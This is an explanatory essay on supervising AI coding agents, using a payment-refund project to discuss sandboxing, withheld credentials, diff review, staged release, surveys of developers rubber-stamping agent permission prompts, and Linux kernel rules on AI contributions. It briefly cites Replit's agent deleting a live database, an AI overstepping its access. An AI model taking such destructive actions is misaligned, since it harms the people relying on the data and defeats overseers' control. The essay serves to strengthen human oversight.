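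The agent then writes each change in an isolated copy of the project. It has a practice account with the payment company, where refunds move no real money, and it has no password for the live database. The engineer stops the agent if it edits the approved tests, changes files outside the plan or keeps failing at the same step. After each change, the build, the tests and the static analysis run automatically, and any failure blocks the change. An AI reviewer adds comments, and the engineer decides which ones matter.

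The engineer who directed the agent reads the diff before asking the second engineer to. At the formal inspection pace of 125 lines an hour, all 900 lines would take each of them more than seven hours. They read only changes 2 and 3 that slowly and the rest at 450 lines an hour, which takes about four hours each. In change 3 they find that the agent's code creates a new number every time it retries a refund, although the plan was right and the tests passed. If the payment company's reply got lost, the retry would look like a new refund and the customer would get the money twice. The engineers send the code back, and would do the same with any part of the payment code that one of them couldn't explain.

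When the second engineer is satisfied, they approve the merge and the tests run again on the combined code. The refund page is behind a switch, a setting that turns a feature on or off without a new release. The switch is still off, so nobody is using the page yet.

The release begins with two support staff, who can issue refunds of up to $50. The engineer on duty can turn the feature off without asking anyone, but only the finance manager can open it to more staff. Any unexplained difference between the shop's records and the payment company's stops the release. Comparing the records would reveal a double payment but not a miscalculation, because both would show the same wrong amount, so the manager also calculates a sample of refunds by hand. If the first week brings 60 refunds with no faults, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5 percent by the rule of three, so the manager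 keeps the limit until there have been 300.

Rolling back a payment feature is harder than rolling back a web page. Turning off the switch prevents new refunds but does not recover money already sent. The team therefore needs a list of every refund the new code has issued and someone with the authority to correct them. The old version of the service can still run because change 1 added a table without altering the existing ones.

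### Plans, actions and finished changes

Approving the plan didn't prevent the mistake with the retry numbers, because an agent can depart from a good plan. Reviewing the diff doesn't catch harm from commands the agent runs while it works. During change 3, for example, the agent might ask to run a command that sends a $38 refund to test its code. This is harmless with the practice account, but if the agent has a password for the live account, the command would send real money to a customer, and the diff would look the same either way.

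Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. The figure for the other respondents was 67 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. Across all respondents, 36 percent often gave this kind of approval when an agent asked to use the internet or an outside service, and 21 percent often did so when it asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

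The most common safeguard in the survey, used by 63 percent of respondents, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Many of these respondents must therefore be relying on a prompt they often click through. Only 20 percent kept or checked a log of what their agents had done.

Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look. Seventy percent of them often did so for some actions, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Perhaps these developers watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each request. It can also be sensible to approve a familiar, harmless command without a close look, so the figures don't show how many approvals were mistakes.

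These habits are self-reported, and the respondents weren't a representative sample. The researchers also discarded about two thirds of the submissions, many because the respondent had finished suspiciously fast. But the results fit the research on automation complacency and suggest that a team shouldn't depend on people reading every request. Wu and colleagues propose sorting actions by risk. In the refund project, the agent could read the project's files and run its tests freely, but would need permission to install a package. It couldn't access the live database, because it wouldn't have the password. Withholding the password works even when the engineer is tired, and Replit's agent had no such limit when it deleted a live database. Nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions when they get fewer permission requests.

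### What developers do in practice

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they supervised agents in the summer of 2025. The developers did much of this work before the agent wrote any code. Some kept a file of standing instructions about the project, or a list of things the agent must never delete. Many also planned with the agent and broke the work into small tasks. One had learned to do this after an agent left alone made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one in another part.

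The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because small tasks finish quickly and are easier to check afterwards. When one developer tried to redirect an agent partway through, it seldom recovered, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. A year later, 57 percent of respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched the output and intervened when necessary. The two groups were too different for this comparison to show that habits had changed.

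Developers intervene more often to correct a misunderstanding than to prevent an accident. In the survey, 65 percent had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54 percent because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51 percent because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34 percent had stepped in to stop a risky command. This is the best reason to spend time on requirements and plans, which address the problems developers report most.

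The developers in the interviews also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. Some checked the plan and assumed the code followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summary, or trusted the agent most in areas they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said. Either of the first two shortcuts would have let the refund service's retry mistake through.

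Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Most developers would probably agree, since 69 percent of those in the survey said that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-written code. Yet 56 percent inspected diffs and 63 percent compared the result with the requirements, while 38 percent relied on automated tests and 12 percent on another AI tool. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Many developers no longer trust reading as a complete check, but they haven't replaced it with anything else.

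### Matching scrutiny to the harm a fault could do

A team that can't read all its code carefully has to decide which parts to read closely. In *Vibe Coding Design Study*, a post on the blog ezyang, the programmer Edward Yang argues that people treat review as all or nothing, as if there were no point in looking at code they won't read line by line. Yang would first ask how much the code's quality matters. It matters more when the code handles money, private data or people's lives, does something irreversible, has many users or runs automatically. It matters less when the code is for one person, stores nothing and produces results that are easy to check.

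Yang describes three ways of working. When the stakes are high, the programmer steers the model closely, so that the result is what they would have written themselves. In exploratory work, they check the overall design and skip details that models rarely get wrong. In pure vibe coding, they don't read the code at all, but they still have to use the program to see whether it works, which Yang finds is the slowest part.

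The table applies this approach to five pieces of software.

| Software | What a fault could do | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| A script that renames copies of one person's photos | Waste a few minutes | Run it and look at the files |
| A weekly sales chart for managers | Lead to a poor decision | Compare several figures with known totals and skim the code |
| The refund page for support staff | Confuse staff and slow them down | Read the diff once and try the page |
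| The refund calculation and payments | Lose money that is hard to recover | Approve examples first, have two people read every line, and release in stages |
| Software that sets the dose on a hospital drug pump | Kill a patient | All of the above, with doctors approving the expected doses, independent tests on the pump itself and proofs where possible |

A program's size is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. If the photo script worked on the only copies of the photos and deleted the originals, it would need much more care, though backing up the photos would be easier than reviewing the code.

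When thorough review isn't practical, Yang recommends lowering the stakes, for example by making a backup. One case is tlparse, a tool used widely at Meta to turn program logs into web pages. The tool changes nothing else, so going back to an old version should be simple. But new versions reached people automatically, and most users didn't know how to run an earlier one. Someone once added colored text to the pages, which made very long files slow to process, and Yang had to remove it. Yang suggests keeping new features in a separate experimental version and making it easy to switch back.

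Quick detection also reduces the harm from mistakes. If the shop issues 200 refunds a day and each is $5 too high, the mistake costs $1,000 when somebody notices after a day, but about $90,000 when an accountant notices after three months.

Reviewers already consider risk when they judge a finished change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 reviewers whether they would accept a change without further explanation if it passed its automated checks. For a small cleanup, 86.2 percent would probably accept a person's change and 73.6 percent an AI's. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4 and 5.4 percent. The gap was widest for reorganised code meant to behave as before, at 52.3 percent for a person's change and 19.7 percent for an AI's. Reviewers always answered the question about AI changes second, and its wording was slightly different, so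 these gaps may be overstated.

There is less evidence that developers match their supervision of agents to the risk. Wu and colleagues asked how much independence people gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1 percent. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems were more likely than the others to approve actions without checking them closely. If the refund team left these choices to habit, the payment code would get close supervision or almost none, depending on who was working on it. The team should therefore write down which kinds of code need which checks before anyone starts.

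### Who answers for the code

Somebody also has to be responsible for the code after the agent has finished. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, takes contributions from thousands of people. Its maintainers can't supervise how each of them works, so the project controls what they submit. Every contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line. It requires the person who submits the code to review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it.

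The rules are stricter still when an AI finds a bug. Unless the bug is trivial, the AI must try to trigger it to show that it is real. It must then write a fix, check that the fix works and list anything it couldn't test. It must never send the result itself. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without reviewing it in detail.

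For part of 2026, the kernel project also asked contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. In a message to the kernel's mailing list, Jonathan Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for recording which model people had used. Maintainers could find the affected code if a court ruled against a model's maker over copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain security flaw. He wasn't sure either would ever prove useful.

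The tag didn't work well. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), it appeared on about 10 percent of 18,533 changes to one version of Linux, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. By November, the request for the tag was gone from the Linux kernel documentation, though contributors submitting work are still supposed to explain how they used AI.

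LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that after a serious failure nobody will be able to tell easily whether an LLM wrote the faulty code. That is a real loss, but people couldn't tell reliably from a tag either, because many contributors leave it out. A company can tell more easily, because it can keep its agents' logs instead of relying on people to remember a tag.

Many other projects have similar rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, which found that 118 had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 percent required a person to be involved and 51 percent required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

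These rules are partly about who checks the code. An agent can write a change quickly, but if the contributor hasn't tested it or can't explain it, the reviewer has to do that work. Among the reviewers in the same survey, 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Most had responded by setting conditions for starting a review: 66.5 percent wanted the automated checks to pass, 56.9 percent wanted a clear description and 41.8 percent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Vague, generic descriptions led 64.9 percent to delay or skip a review, and very large, undivided changes led 51.0 percent to do the same.

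The refund team can apply the same principle by making the first engineer responsible for explaining, in each pull request, what the change does, how they tested it and who will look after it. One reviewer in the survey wanted AI-written database changes to come with a note on how to undo them, which would suit change 1.

But making engineers responsible for code doesn't ensure that they understand it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46 percent worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. If a manager holds an engineer responsible for 900 lines but allows only an hour to read them, the engineer will be blamed for mistakes they had little chance of finding. Wu and colleagues therefore advise managers to count supervision as work and allow time for it.

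### Does the right workflow already solve the problem?

In *Writing High Quality Production Code with LLMs is a Solved Problem*, an Airbnb engineer who writes as escobyte reports using LLMs for 99 percent of their code at a company with more than 1,000 separate services. escobyte argues that people who get poor results treat the model as a magic wand when it is a power tool.

The engineer's method resembles the first half of the refund project. They explain the problem, ask for a proposal with alternatives, and forbid the model to write code until they approve. The agreed approach becomes a short specification and then a list of tasks, and the engineer repeats the conversation for each task. In the essay's example, a request to build a whole billing system at once will fail, but the model can define the data format, then write the interface, then write the tax calculation. The engineer never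 uses an LLM for production code that they don't fundamentally understand, so the essay argues for close human control.

The essay gives no measurements, such as fault counts, comparisons with another method or the time the work took. It also acknowledges that the results depend on the engineer's skill, and its author has 13 years of experience as a senior engineer. The method may well solve the five problems that the essay lists, which include broken code, ignored instructions and repeated failed fixes, but an engineer can see all five while working. The list doesn't include silent errors, and experience is a poor guide to these because they can go unnoticed.

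Other research supports some steps of the refund project much better than others.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Written requirements and an approved plan | Mostly custom. Misunderstood tasks are the most common reason for stepping in, but asking agents for a plan did little to stop code from decaying in SlopCodeBench |
| Five small changes | Correlation. AI reviewers miss more bugs in larger diffs |
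| Tests agreed before the code | Experiments, though small or on older models |
| Limits on what the agent can reach | Accidents in which agents had too much access |
| Approving individual actions | Custom. Many people approve without looking closely |
| Automated checks | Direct evidence, for the faults they cover |
| Two people reading the diff | Experiments with planted faults, in which different readers noticed different things |
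| Staged release and rollback | Arithmetic and long practice at companies such as Google |

A step that rests on custom may still be worth keeping. Approving a plan takes the refund team perhaps half an hour, and in this example it prevented double payments. A team that is short of time should cut back on approval prompts before it gives up the agreed tests or the limits on access. A team could also test whether planning helps by choosing at random which routine changes need an approved plan, then counting the faults found in each group over the next six months.
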